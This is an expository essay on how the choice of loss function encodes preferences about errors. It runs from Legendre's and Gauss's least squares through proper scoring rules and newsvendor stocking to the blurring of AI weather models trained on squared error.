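# Loss functions chosen for mathematical convenience and the values they encode

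## What a loss function is and how to read preferences from it

A loss function is a rule that gives each combination of a prediction and an outcome a number for how bad it is. Statisticians, engineers, economists and computer scientists all use such rules, but control engineers usually call them cost functions, forecasters often call them scores, and economists tend to reverse the sign and call the result utility. Much of machine learning consists of choosing a loss function and then adjusting a model to minimize its average loss on past data. The idea is far older than computers. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, the statistician Jerzy Neyman (1956) credited the notion of a "cost function for faulty judgments" to Laplace and after him to Gauss, who settled on the square of the error.

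Because a low loss on one case can make up for a high loss on another, the choice of loss determines which errors a system will accept to avoid others. Several of the most common losses, especially squared error, became standard largely because they made problems solvable. People who choose a loss for that reason also adopt the preferences it encodes, usually without having considered them. Working out these preferences takes little more than arithmetic.

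### The best single forecast

A loss function L(x, y) gives the loss when the forecast is x and the outcome is y. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, interprets L as the monetary or societal cost of taking an action when a particular outcome follows. Forecasting is the special case in which the action is naming a number. Because the forecaster does not yet know the outcome, the best forecast under L is the x with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of L(x, y) over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

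Training a model works the same way, with data in place of probabilities. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard form. A model with adjustable parameters turns each input into a prediction, and training searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss over N past cases, often with an extra penalty for complicated models.

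Suppose that a delivery takes 10 minutes with probability two fifths, and 20, 30 or 80 minutes with probability one fifth each, and that the customer gets a single number as a forecast. The table gives the expected loss of four forecasts under four loss functions. In the last column, the loss is 9 for each minute the forecast is too low and 1 for each minute it is too high.

| Forecast (minutes) | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of missing the exact time | Nine-to-one loss |
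|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,080 | 20 | 0.6 | 180 |
| 20 | 780 | 18 | 0.8 | 130 |
| 30 | 680 | 20 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 80 | 3,180 | 50 | 0.8 | 50 |

The best forecast is therefore 30 minutes under squared error, 20 under absolute error, 10 if only exact hits count and 80 under the nine-to-one loss. The probabilities are the same in every column, so the whole difference between 10 and 80 comes from the loss.

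Under squared error, the expected loss of a forecast x is [2(x − 10)² + (x − 20)² + (x − 30)² + (x − 80)²]/5. The five outcomes add up to 150, so the slope of this expression is 2(x − 30). The slope is negative below 30 and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest at 30, the mean. The same holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If m is the mean, the expected squared error of x equals the variance plus (x − m)², and since the variance does not depend on x, x = m minimizes the expected loss.

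Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by a minute adds a minute of error for every outcome below it and removes a minute for every outcome above it, so raising it helps only until the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side. If each minute too low adds a to the loss and each minute too high adds b, the best forecast is the a/(a + b) quantile. Here a is nine times b, so the best forecast is the 0.9 quantile, the shortest time within which at least nine in ten deliveries arrive. If the loss counts only exact hits, the best forecast is the mode, the most probable value. On a continuous scale an exact hit has probability zero, so the loss needs a tolerance band, and the best forecast is the midpoint of the band that holds the most probability.

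As Gneiting recounts, the mean is the best forecast under a whole family of losses. Squared error is, up to a constant factor, the only one of them that depends on the size of the error alone. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the mean, median and mode coincide, so the choice among the symmetric losses doesn't change the best forecast. Delivery times have a long tail of slow deliveries, so the choice does matter for them.

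### Four questions to put to any loss

A loss function determines how many small errors count as much as one large error. Under squared error, a ten-minute error has a loss of 100 and a one-minute error has a loss of 1, so one ten-minute error equals a hundred one-minute errors. Under absolute error it equals ten. If only exact hits count, it equals one, since being a minute out is as bad as being an hour out. The figure of 100 comes from the exponent, not from anything about deliveries. Squaring also makes rare extremes weigh heavily on the forecast. If the slowest delivery took 180 minutes instead of 80, the squared-error forecast (the mean) would rise from 30 to 50, while the absolute-error forecast (the median) would stay at 20.

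Squared and absolute error are symmetric: a parcel that comes twenty minutes before the stated time is penalised as much as one that comes twenty minutes after it, though most customers would probably not consider the two equally bad. Some losses are asymmetric in ways that are hard to spot from the formula. One is the absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the outcome. A forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% wrong on this measure, whereas a forecast that is too high can be wrong by any percentage, so low forecasts do well. In the delivery example, the best forecast on this measure is 10 minutes. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome reverses the bias and raises the best forecast to 80 minutes. In three surveys of businesses and organisations between 1995 and 2007 that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage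 error, and 10% or fewer used squared error. Probably few of these firms wanted to underforecast demand or costs systematically.

A loss function also determines how errors are combined across cases, people and moments. An average adds up cases one by one, so ten late deliveries to ten customers count the same as ten late deliveries to one customer, who may by then have switched to another company. The total is also the same whether the errors are spread over a year or fall in the same week. Software usually sets these weights by default, and in most projects nobody has asked whether equal weights are right, though they may well be. *Loss Functions*, a page in the documentation of the neural-network library theanets, explains that errors of 0.1 in any two components of a model's output count the same, and that every training example has equal importance, unless the user supplies other weights.

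Finally, anything left out of the loss formula has no influence on the result. A loss L(x, y) for delivery times does not depend on whether the parcel holds medicine or socks, or whether the customer stayed at home all afternoon because of the forecast. One can add these factors to the formula, but somebody has to measure them first.

### Losses for probabilities

Many systems give probabilities instead of single numbers, and they need a different kind of loss. One is log loss, which machine-learning researchers also call cross-entropy. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster reports a probability p that a coin will land heads, the loss is −log p after heads and −log(1 − p) after tails. If the coin lands heads seven times in ten, the expected loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero shows that this is lowest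 at p = 0.7, the true probability. With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9.

A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. In the general definition given by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution Q, no reported distribution P has a lower expected loss than Q itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. They trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" and proposed the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Some reasonable-looking losses are not proper. If we use the absolute difference between p and the outcome instead of the squared difference, the expected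 loss for the coin becomes 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who knows that the chance is 70% would do best to report 100%.

Proper rules agree on which report is best, but they can disagree about which of two flawed reports is better. Suppose one forecaster gives the coin a 0.88 chance of heads and another gives it 0.5. Brier's score favours the first (0.242 against 0.250), while log loss favours the second (0.693 against 0.726) because it penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. Compared with the second forecaster, the first loses 2.2 times as much on each tail as they gain on each head under Brier's score, and 2.5 times as much under log loss. Heads come up about 2.3 times as often as tails, so the gains outweigh the losses only under Brier's score. Such disagreements are normal, since practically every real model is imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel note that they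 persist even with unlimited data, and conclude that users must choose the rule carefully for the application at hand.

Log loss has two further features that the coin example doesn't show: it has no upper limit, and it ignores how far a forecast was from the outcome. According to the slides for the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), an image-classification contest that uses log loss as one of its measures, giving the true class a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of 6.9 on that image. A probability of zero would make the loss infinite. Now suppose a delivery takes 30 minutes. Two forecasters each gave 30 minutes a probability of 0.1, but one put the remaining 0.9 on 20 minutes and the other put it on 80. Both get a log loss of 2.3, although the first was nearly right. The continuous ranked probability score, a proper rule that meteorologists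 favour for quantities on a scale, takes distance into account and gives the first forecaster 8.1 and the second 40.5.

### What makes a loss convenient

A loss function is mathematically convenient if it is easy to minimise. Smoothness helps because the slope of a smooth loss shows which way to adjust each parameter. It also helps if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, because any low point the search finds is then the lowest. Ciampiconi and colleagues add that, at least for simple models, a smooth and strictly convex loss can allow a solution by formula, without any search. If the total loss is a sum over cases, a computer can estimate the slope from a small random batch of them, which makes training on very large datasets practical.

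For linear models, squared error has all these properties. With a single forecast, the formula is "take the average". The exact-hit loss has almost none of them. In the delivery example, moving a forecast from 41 to 42 minutes doesn't change the loss, so the slope is zero and doesn't show that 10 would be better. In classification, where the prediction is a category, counting mistakes is often the natural measure, but it has the same defect. *Supervised Learning: No Loss No Cry* (2020) describes how researchers gradually replaced mistake counts in learning algorithms with more tractable losses, and how a "zoo" of these substitutes grew from the late 1990s. By 2004, a theoretical paper, *Are Loss Functions All the Same?*, could assume convexity and remark that every loss in common use was convex.

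In a post on his blog hunch.net from about 2005, the machine-learning researcher John Langford objected to choosing losses for convenience. He preferred the view that the problem determines the loss. On the other view he described, the person solving the problem picks a loss that makes the optimisation tractable. He called losses picked this way "losses-of-convenience" and compared the practice to looking for lost keys where the light is. As an example, he said that someone would have won a recent contest scored by log loss if they had not given a very low probability to a single outcome that occurred.

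*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, by the contest's organisers Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006), gives the results. In one task, entrants had to give a probability distribution for the distance of a pointer from two cameras, and the true distances lay in about ten clusters. Jukka Kohonen and Jukka Suomela submitted very narrow distributions. One of their 500 test predictions fell in the wrong cluster, and their average log loss was 209.4, compared with 4.94 for a baseline that ignored the inputs and −2.08 for the winner. (Log loss can be negative when it uses probability densities.) Without that one prediction, whose log loss must have been more than 100,000, they would have come first.

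Langford thought log loss's unbounded penalty for confident mistakes was unfair, since losses in the real world are often bounded. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues conceded that the penalty might seem too strong, but they argued that anyone who takes probabilities seriously should discourage certainty that turns out to be wrong, and that a forecaster with n observations has little basis for probabilities smaller than 1/n. A reader of Langford's blog pointed out that for someone sending data down a wire, log loss measures message length, because an event with a low probability gets a long code word. Another reader defended convex substitutes because theorists had proved useful links between them and the number of mistakes. Langford answered that he did not consider any particular loss always inappropriate. That seems right, since the same formula can measure a real loss in one application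 and be a mathematical convenience in another.

### Training loss, evaluation measure and what users care about

The loss that a model minimises in training, the measure by which somebody later judges it, and the things its users care about can all differ, though discussions of loss functions often treat them as the same. A delivery firm might train its model on squared error, report percentage error to its managers, and serve customers who mind a late delivery nine times as much as an early one. The model would forecast 30 minutes, but a forecast of 10 would score best on the managers' measure and a forecast of 80 would suit the customers best.

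A skilled forecaster can score badly when her forecast doesn't match the measure used to evaluate it. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and forecast its true mean each day, with an "optimist" who always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" who always forecast 0.05. The statistician won on squared error. The pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and beat her on percentage error by a factor of about eighteen, while the optimist won when the error was relative to the forecast. The statistician knew the process, but nobody had told her the measure. A forecaster with the same knowledge who adapted to each measure matched her on squared error and beat everyone on the other three. Gneiting therefore recommends that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific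 feature, such as the mean or a quantile, and use a measure that fits it.

When people know how they will be scored, they optimize for the score. In another task of the same contest, the targets were whole numbers of pixels. One team placed extremely narrow spikes of probability on the whole numbers, which can make log loss on densities arbitrarily low, and scored −3.9. The best entry before the deadline that did not exploit this flaw scored 5.25. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues concluded that the loss had biased what participants submitted, and that good losses for probabilistic predictions are hard to define. Counting mistakes is a cruder measure with a different flaw. On a dataset where about 9% of cases were positive, it could not distinguish the entries from a rule that always answered "no", although log loss showed that several of them had learned something. The Technical University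 of Denmark warns its contestants about a similar problem with calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. It describes a model that gives each of 57 classes a probability of 1/57 for every image as "perfectly calibrated and perfectly useless".

One response is to decide what the prediction should mean and then choose a loss to match. Langford recommended this in *Loss Function Semantics* (2007) and listed some options: squared loss for the mean, absolute loss for the median, its variants for other quantiles, and log loss for the shortest description of the data. A commenter objected that decision theory starts with the user's loss and derives everything else from it. Langford agreed that people often start from a loss, but replied that newcomers to the field can find theirs hard to specify. In another post he gave reasons why even experts may be unable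 to use the loss that the world imposes. The prediction may feed into a process too complicated to trace the harm back to it, or another system may require an input with a fixed meaning, such as a probability. Or nobody may know the correct loss until they deploy something and see what goes wrong.

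## Squared error, from Gauss to stock forecasts

Scientists were minimising errors before anyone proposed squaring them. Around 1760 the astronomer Roger Boscovich wanted to fit a straight line to five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude, each from a different latitude, to test whether the earth bulges at the equator. He chose the line with the smallest total absolute error among those whose errors cancelled out. Absolute error remained the usual criterion for another generation, according to the statistician Stephen Portnoy's article *The shock of the mean* (Significance, 2018). Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the median minimises it, but he offered no way to find the best fit for problems with several unknowns, such as the orbit of a comet.

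### Legendre's equations

In *On Least Squares*, an appendix to his 1805 book on the orbits of comets, the mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed minimising the sum of the squared errors. Observers usually have more equations than unknowns, so no solution makes every error zero, and "a degree of arbitrariness necessarily enters" into how they distribute the errors. Legendre thought no principle for distributing them was "more general, more exact, and more easy of application". The ordinary average of repeated measurements is a special case of his method.

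The ease of application is simple to show. Suppose an observer wants to fit a line y = a + bx to n observations. The total squared error is Σ(y − a − bx)², where Σ means the sum over all observations. Setting its slope to zero, first for a and then for b, gives two equations:

Σy = na + bΣx

Σxy = aΣx + bΣx²

These are linear equations in two unknowns. They are easy to solve by elimination and have exactly one solution unless all the x values are the same. A problem with six unknowns gives six such equations. Legendre pointed out that some coefficients recur from one equation to the next, which saves work, and that an observer can drop an observation by subtracting its contribution from each sum.

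Absolute error gives no such equations. The slope of an absolute error is +1 or −1 whatever its size, so the total slope jumps as the line passes an observation. Carl Friedrich Gauss noted in 1809 that the best fit under absolute error passes exactly through as many observations as there are unknowns, and that the other observations affect the fit only by which side of it they fall on. One could therefore find the best fit by trying every combination of observations. An orbit has six unknowns, so ten observations would give 210 combinations and 50 observations nearly 16 million. Portnoy thinks this would have been feasible for many of Gauss's smaller datasets, but it would have been far more work than solving six equations once.

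Legendre also favoured squares for a reason unrelated to computation. He thought they established an equilibrium among the errors and kept the extremes from "exerting an undue influence". Squaring does keep the largest errors small, but it does so by letting the most unusual observations pull the fit towards themselves. Legendre's remedy was to reject any observation whose error still looked too large and then solve again. The historian Oscar Sheynin (2014) points out in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares* that Legendre's stated aim of confining the extreme errors within the narrowest limits belongs to a different rule. That rule minimises the single largest error, which amounts to raising the exponent from two towards infinity.

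### Gauss's two justifications

Gauss offended Legendre by announcing in 1809 that he had used the principle since 1795. He also tried to justify it from probability, which Legendre had not done. *C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares* (Sheynin, 2014) sets out his argument, which starts from the axiom that the average of many measurements is the most probable value of the quantity, or very close to it. Gauss concluded that for this to be true, errors must follow the normal curve, on which an error of size x has a probability density proportional to exp(−h²x²), where h measures the precision of the instrument. If the errors are independent, their joint density is the product of the separate densities, which is proportional to exp(−h²Σx²). This is highest when the sum of squares is lowest, so the most probable values of the unknowns are the least-squares values.

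In this argument, the square comes from an assumption about how errors are distributed, not from a judgement about how much they matter. Laplace had already found the curve that justifies absolute error in the same way, which falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. In principle, one could use data to choose between the two curves. Several historians have objected that Gauss's reasoning is circular, because he derived the normal curve from the average and the main reason to trust the average is that errors are normal. Magnus (2022), in *Gauss on least-squares and maximum-likelihood estimation*, defends him, arguing that Gauss proved a correct but narrow result, for one unknown and observations that take only two distinct values, and then proposed normal errors as a reasonable assumption. That clears Gauss of a logical mistake, but the case for squares still rests on the habit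 of taking averages.

Gauss himself was not satisfied, and in a memoir presented in 1821 and published in 1823 he dropped the normal curve and treated the square directly as a measure of loss. In G. W. Stewart's translation, which Portnoy quotes, Gauss calls Laplace's use of absolute error a convention "no less arbitrary than mine". Gauss thought that no mathematical proof could show whether an error of double size is exactly as bad as the single error made twice, or worse, and that the question could be settled "only by an arbitrary decision". He preferred squares because Laplace's convention "violates continuity and hence resists analytic treatment", while his own gave results of "wonderful simplicity and generality". *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions* (Hennig and Kutlukaya, 2007) gives a reason to think he was right about the proof, since anyone who tried to find the best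 loss function by optimisation would need another loss function to define "best".

The same memoir contains what is now called the Gauss–Markov theorem. Suppose the errors average zero, are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. Then among all estimates that are weighted sums of the observations and correct on average, the least-squares estimates have the smallest variance. The errors need not be normal. But the variance of such an estimate is its average squared error, so the theorem justifies least squares only if we already accept squared error as the standard. According to *The Method of Least Squares*, an online survey of the historical proofs, critics accused Gauss of begging the question. The theorem also doesn't cover estimates such as the median, which is not a weighted sum of this kind. If errors follow Laplace's sharp-peaked curve, the median of a large sample has about half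 the variance of the average, so it is better even by Gauss's own measure.

Few later users seem to have known of Gauss's admission. The 1823 memoir is extremely hard to read, and Sheynin believes this is one reason so many textbook authors presented the 1809 argument instead. He adds that ordinary statisticians did not know the 1823 justification until at least the middle of the twentieth century. Anyone who learned least squares from such a textbook would have seen it derived from the normal curve, with no hint that Gauss had called the choice arbitrary. Hennig and Kutlukaya attribute the continued dominance of squared error to its simple mathematics and to the way frequent use of a standard method confirms it as the standard.

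The computational reason for preferring squared error has largely gone. Linear programming, a twentieth-century technique for minimising linear expressions under constraints, easily finds the best fit under absolute error, and Portnoy notes that it is sometimes faster than least squares. He also argues that absolute error is more natural because it has the same units as the measurement. This argument seems less convincing, since the harm from an error need not be proportional to its size.

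### When the choice makes no difference

The best defence of squared error is that other losses often lead to the same forecast. Sherman (1958), in *Non-mean-square error criteria*, complained that engineering texts often presented other criteria as physically significant, then set them aside as mathematically unmanageable. He showed that for Gaussian processes, in which the values at different times jointly follow a normal distribution, all the criteria in three recent textbooks gave the same predictor as squared error. Rudolf Kalman used this result in the 1960 paper that introduced the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving system from noisy measurements.

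The general theorem requires the distribution of the outcome, given everything the forecaster knows, to be symmetric with a single peak. It also requires the loss to depend only on the size of the error and never fall as the error grows. The centre of the distribution is then a best forecast under every such loss, including losses that square the error, cube its size or stop growing at some limit.

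The proof uses only the exact-hit loss with a tolerance band. Under that loss, the best forecast is the midpoint of the band that holds the most probability. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, that band is centred on the peak, whatever its width. Any loss that grows with the size of the error is a weighted sum of tolerance-band losses of different widths. The peak minimises every term, so it minimises the total.

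All three conditions can fail. The delivery times in the previous section had a long tail on one side, and their mean and median differed by ten minutes. A distribution can also have two peaks. Suppose a wholesaler expects a customer to order either 100 crates or none, with equal probability. The best forecast under squared error is 50, although the customer will never order that amount. (Weather models trained on squared error smooth out storms for a similar reason.) If the wholesaler only needs to be within ten crates, a forecast of 50 always fails, while 0 or 100 succeeds half the time. A forecast of 50 is still optimal for any symmetric convex loss, because for convex losses the distribution only has to be symmetric.

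In business, squared error probably fails most often because forecasts that are too high and too low have unequal costs. The economist Clive Granger, in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), argued that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and will frequently be non-symmetric. He proposed adding a constant to the usual predictor. He proved that under fairly general conditions the constant is zero when costs are symmetric, and he gave an expression for it when costs rise in proportion to the error but at different rates on the two sides. For example, if the outcome is normally distributed and a forecast that is too low costs nine times as much per unit as one that is too high, the best forecast is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations.

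Granger called his repair useful but suboptimal, and the normal case shows why. The forecaster should add about 13 to the mean when the standard deviation is 10, and about 38 when it is 30. *Optimal prediction under asymmetric loss* finds that the best bias generally changes over time, along with the uncertainty. A forecaster with unequal costs therefore has to forecast the spread as well as the mean, which is all that minimising squared error requires. A forecast that is persistently too high may come from a competent forecaster who knows that shortages are expensive.

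### What to keep on the shelf

Slow-moving stock violates all three conditions. Retailers call demand intermittent when most days have no sales and a few have several. Suppose demand for a perishable product is 0 on six days in ten, 1 on two days and 5 on two days, and the shop must decide each morning how many to stock. The table shows the results over ten days if a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold item.

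| Daily stock | Units sold | Sales missed | Units left over | Total absolute error | Cost at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 108 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 78 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 68 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

Absolute error treats missed sales and leftovers as equally bad, so the best forecast is the median, 0. A shop that stocked to this forecast would sell nothing. Under squared error the best forecast is the mean, 1.2. If the shop rounded this to 1, it would meet a third of the demand. Stocking 5 costs the least, even though the shop then throws away three items for each one it sells.

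Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must order before knowing the day's demand and cannot return unsold copies. A missed sale costs the lost profit, and a leftover costs its purchase price minus anything the seller can recover. If an item costs 20 cents and sells for $2, a missed sale costs $1.80 and a leftover 20 cents, which gives the ratio of nine to one. The newsvendor rule is the quantile formula from the previous section. At this ratio, the seller should stock the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least 0.9. For this product, the best quantity is 0 if the cost ratio is below 1.5, 1 if it is between 1.5 and 4, and 5 if it is above 4. The squared-error forecast of 1.2 is optimal only if the ratio is exactly 4, when every quantity from 1 to 5 costs the same on average.

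A firm can run into this problem even if it never trains a model on absolute error. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) warns that many people treat fitting a model and evaluating it as unrelated activities. Choosing the method with the lowest absolute error favors forecasts close to the median. For intermittent demand, a constant forecast of zero will always be among the most accurate on that measure. Percentage error doesn't solve the problem, because it would require dividing by zero on six days in ten.

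The mean has one practical advantage over the other forecasts in that means add up. Thirty daily means of 1.2 units add up to 36, which is about what the shop will sell in 30 days if it always has enough stock. The daily medians add up to 0 and the daily 0.9 quantiles to 150. This matters to firms that need the forecasts for individual shops to add up to the forecast for the region. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* calls percentage error "inherently nonsensical" for judging such forecasts and suggests that absolute error may be too.

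So the purchasing department needs a high quantile, while the finance department probably wants the mean. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that mean forecasts are optimal only in a very limited set of situations and that forecasters should generally supply the whole distribution. Each department could then apply its own costs. But forecasting a distribution is harder than forecasting its mean, and someone still has to estimate the cost of a missed sale.

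### Forecasters who do not know the measure

Universities and businesses have tended to score forecasts differently. In the 2008 volumes of twelve journals that Gneiting surveyed, 177 of the 208 papers that scored forecasts used squared error, and 17 used absolute percentage error. Businesses in surveys from 1995 onwards preferred percentage error to squared error. In a 1982 survey, 27% of respondents used squared error and 9% used percentage error, so business practice may have changed, although the surveys questioned different people. An analyst who learns forecasting from the academic literature could easily spend years forecasting means for an employer who scores percentage errors.

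Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price illustrates how much the choice of loss function can matter. The statistician who forecast the true mean each day would have had to multiply all her forecasts by 0.455 to minimize absolute error, and by 2.366 to minimize error relative to the forecast. To minimize percentage error, she should have forecast practically zero every day, which would have cut her average error from about 258,000 times the outcome to 100 percent of it.

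Most people who ask for a forecast don't specify which summary of the distribution they want. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that survey organisers ask forecasters of growth or profits for their "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters may answer with a mean, others with a median or another quantile. Two economists who publish different growth forecasts may therefore agree completely about the probabilities. Stephan Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, raised the same issue about the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods.

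Machine-learning research has the same problem. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports that papers at top conferences, including winners of best-paper awards, regularly use inadequate benchmarks or unsuitable error measures. Some use percentage error on data it clearly doesn't suit, apparently because the researchers consider it a generic measure for time series.

*Forecasting and loss functions* argues that a single forecast has too many uses for anyone to match the fitting loss to each of them, and that there is little evidence that matching would change which methods perform best. Forecasts do have many uses, but that is a better argument for supplying a distribution than for using squared error. The claim about performance concerns how methods rank, and a shop that has found the best method still has to decide whether to stock its median, its mean or its 0.9 quantile.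 In the example above, that decision makes the difference between selling nothing and selling twelve units.

### Firms that chose their own loss

Some firms have chosen a loss deliberately. In 2022 Uber's engineers described DeepETA, a model that predicts arrival times and uses an asymmetric Huber loss. An ordinary Huber loss squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme trips have less influence than they would under squared error. The asymmetric version adds a setting that controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates.

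Hennig and Kutlukaya describe a choice of this kind in more detail. Their client wanted to predict the turnover of possible new branches from six variables, such as the number of people living nearby and the number of competitors. They disguised the client as a restaurant chain, but the results are authentic apart from some rescaling. They used data on 154 existing branches to compare five ways of fitting a linear formula: ordinary least squares and four robust methods, which limit the influence of unusual branches. For each branch, they fitted the formula to the other 153 and recorded the prediction error.

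They began by asking whether overestimates were worse than underestimates. An overestimate could lead the chain to waste money on a poor site, and an underestimate could lead it to turn down a good one. They treated money lost and money never earned as equally bad, so they kept the loss symmetric. Next they considered how the loss should grow with the size of the error. Suppose one formula is wrong by 10,000 and 10 at two branches, and another by 9,990 and 20. Squared error favours the second formula, although the total error is the same. They also reasoned that a manager who discovers a huge error after a few months can cut staff, run a campaign or close the branch, so the exact size of a huge error hardly matters.

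Their final loss expressed the error as a percentage of turnover and squared it, up to a limit beyond which they counted every prediction as "essentially useless". The company first set the limit at 10%, then raised it to 20% when no method came that close for even a third of the branches. The table ranks the methods under each loss, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Squared error | Absolute error | 10% limit | 20% limit | Branches predicted within 20% |
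|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's M-estimator | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 83 |
| Least squares | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 81 |
| MM-estimator | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 85 |
| Bisquare M-estimator | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 86 |
| Least median of squares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 75 |

Least squares ranked second under squared error but last under the loss that the company accepted. The practical gain was modest. The winning method's average loss was about 5% lower than that of least squares, and it gave useful predictions for only four more branches. These figures also measure errors on existing branches, not profits from new ones. Changing the limit from 10% to 20% moved the MM-estimator from fourth place to first, so a purpose-built loss can be as sensitive to a debatable number as squared error is to its exponent.

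Hennig and Kutlukaya thought an even higher limit would have been reasonable. They also considered a loss that levelled off gradually between 20% and 40%, but this "would have been difficult to negotiate with the company". They could explain a single cut-off to managers, who could then choose the number themselves.

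## AI weather forecasts trained on squared error

Weather services have traditionally made forecasts by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. In 2023, several groups released AI models that learn from past weather instead, and these matched or beat the leading physics-based system in forecasts up to ten days ahead. One of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, takes two recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Each prediction consists of about 86 million numbers on a quarter-degree grid. Feeding a prediction back in as input extends the forecast by another six hours.

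GraphCast and most of its contemporaries were trained on squared error. Their forecasts are good on average, but the maps look blurred. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), Subich, Husain and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry attribute the blurring to the loss function. They show a GraphCast forecast of winter storm Eunice, from February 2022, in which the storm is too weak and too smooth three and a half days ahead.

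### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 metres per second in one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal probability, and leave the other cell calm. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, summed over the two cells.

| Forecast | Storm hits cell A | Storm hits cell B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm in cell A | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| No storm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
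| Half-strength storm in both cells | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell has an error of 200, made up of 100 for the wind it misses in one cell and 100 for the wind it wrongly predicts in the other. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with no storm has an error of only 100. The forecast with the lowest error in the table is a weak storm in both cells, which is the mean of the two possible outcomes but cannot happen. If the storm could hit any of four cells, the average error would be 150 for a full storm in one cell, 100 for no storm, and 75 for a quarter-strength storm in all four.

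Forecasters who use physics-based models have known about the double penalty for decades, mostly as a nuisance that makes models harder to compare, because a model with finer detail has more chances to misplace something. The penalty matters more when squared error is the training loss, because the model then learns to avoid it by blurring its forecasts.

Subich and colleagues worked out how much blurring is optimal. Let Y be the true value of a weather variable, measured from its long-run average in units of its standard deviation, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. Let the forecast X have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

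E(X − Y)² = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY) = σ² + 1 − 2σρ.

The chaos of the atmosphere limits ρ, the correlation between forecasts and the real weather, but a model can still adjust σ, the variability of its forecasts relative to the real weather. The expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2ρσ. Its slope with respect to σ is 2(σ − ρ), so the error is lowest at σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the best forecast varies only 0.6 times as much as the real weather and has an expected error of 0.36 + 1 − 0.72 = 0.64. A forecast with the same correlation and realistic variability (σ = 1) has an expected error of 0.80. If ρ is below 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability does worse than forecasting the long-run average every day, which has an expected error of 1.

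The same algebra holds for whole maps. Any weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, and the squared error of the map is the sum of the squared errors of its waves. The optimal forecast hardly damps waves thousands of kilometres long, which are predictable for days, but flattens short waves, which soon become unpredictable. Subich and colleagues tracked waves about 400 km long during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast. After a rapid initial adjustment, the strength of the waves closely matched their correlation with the truth, in line with the formula. The model first smoothed these waves, then restored some of their strength as it learned to predict them.

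The neural network's design seems to matter little here. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models with very different architectures and found that every one trained on squared error lost energy at fine scales.

Blurring is harmless for some purposes. Large-scale winds steer tropical cyclones, so GraphCast still forecasts their tracks better than conventional models do. But the cyclones themselves are smaller than those winds, and blurring makes them appear too weak in the forecast. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know both a cyclone's track and its strength.

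### Separating strength from position

Squared error can be rearranged as follows:

σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ).

The term (σ − 1)² penalises forecasts that vary too much or too little. The other term penalises poor correlation, but a model can also reduce it by damping its forecasts, because it contains the factor σ. Subich and colleagues replaced that factor with the larger of the two variances, σ² and 1, so damping no longer reduces the term. At ρ = 0.6 the realistic forecast still scores 0.80, but the damped forecast now scores 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96. They applied this loss to each wavelength separately. The loss has no settings to tune, but the relative weight of its two terms comes from the algebra of squared error, not from users' stated preferences.

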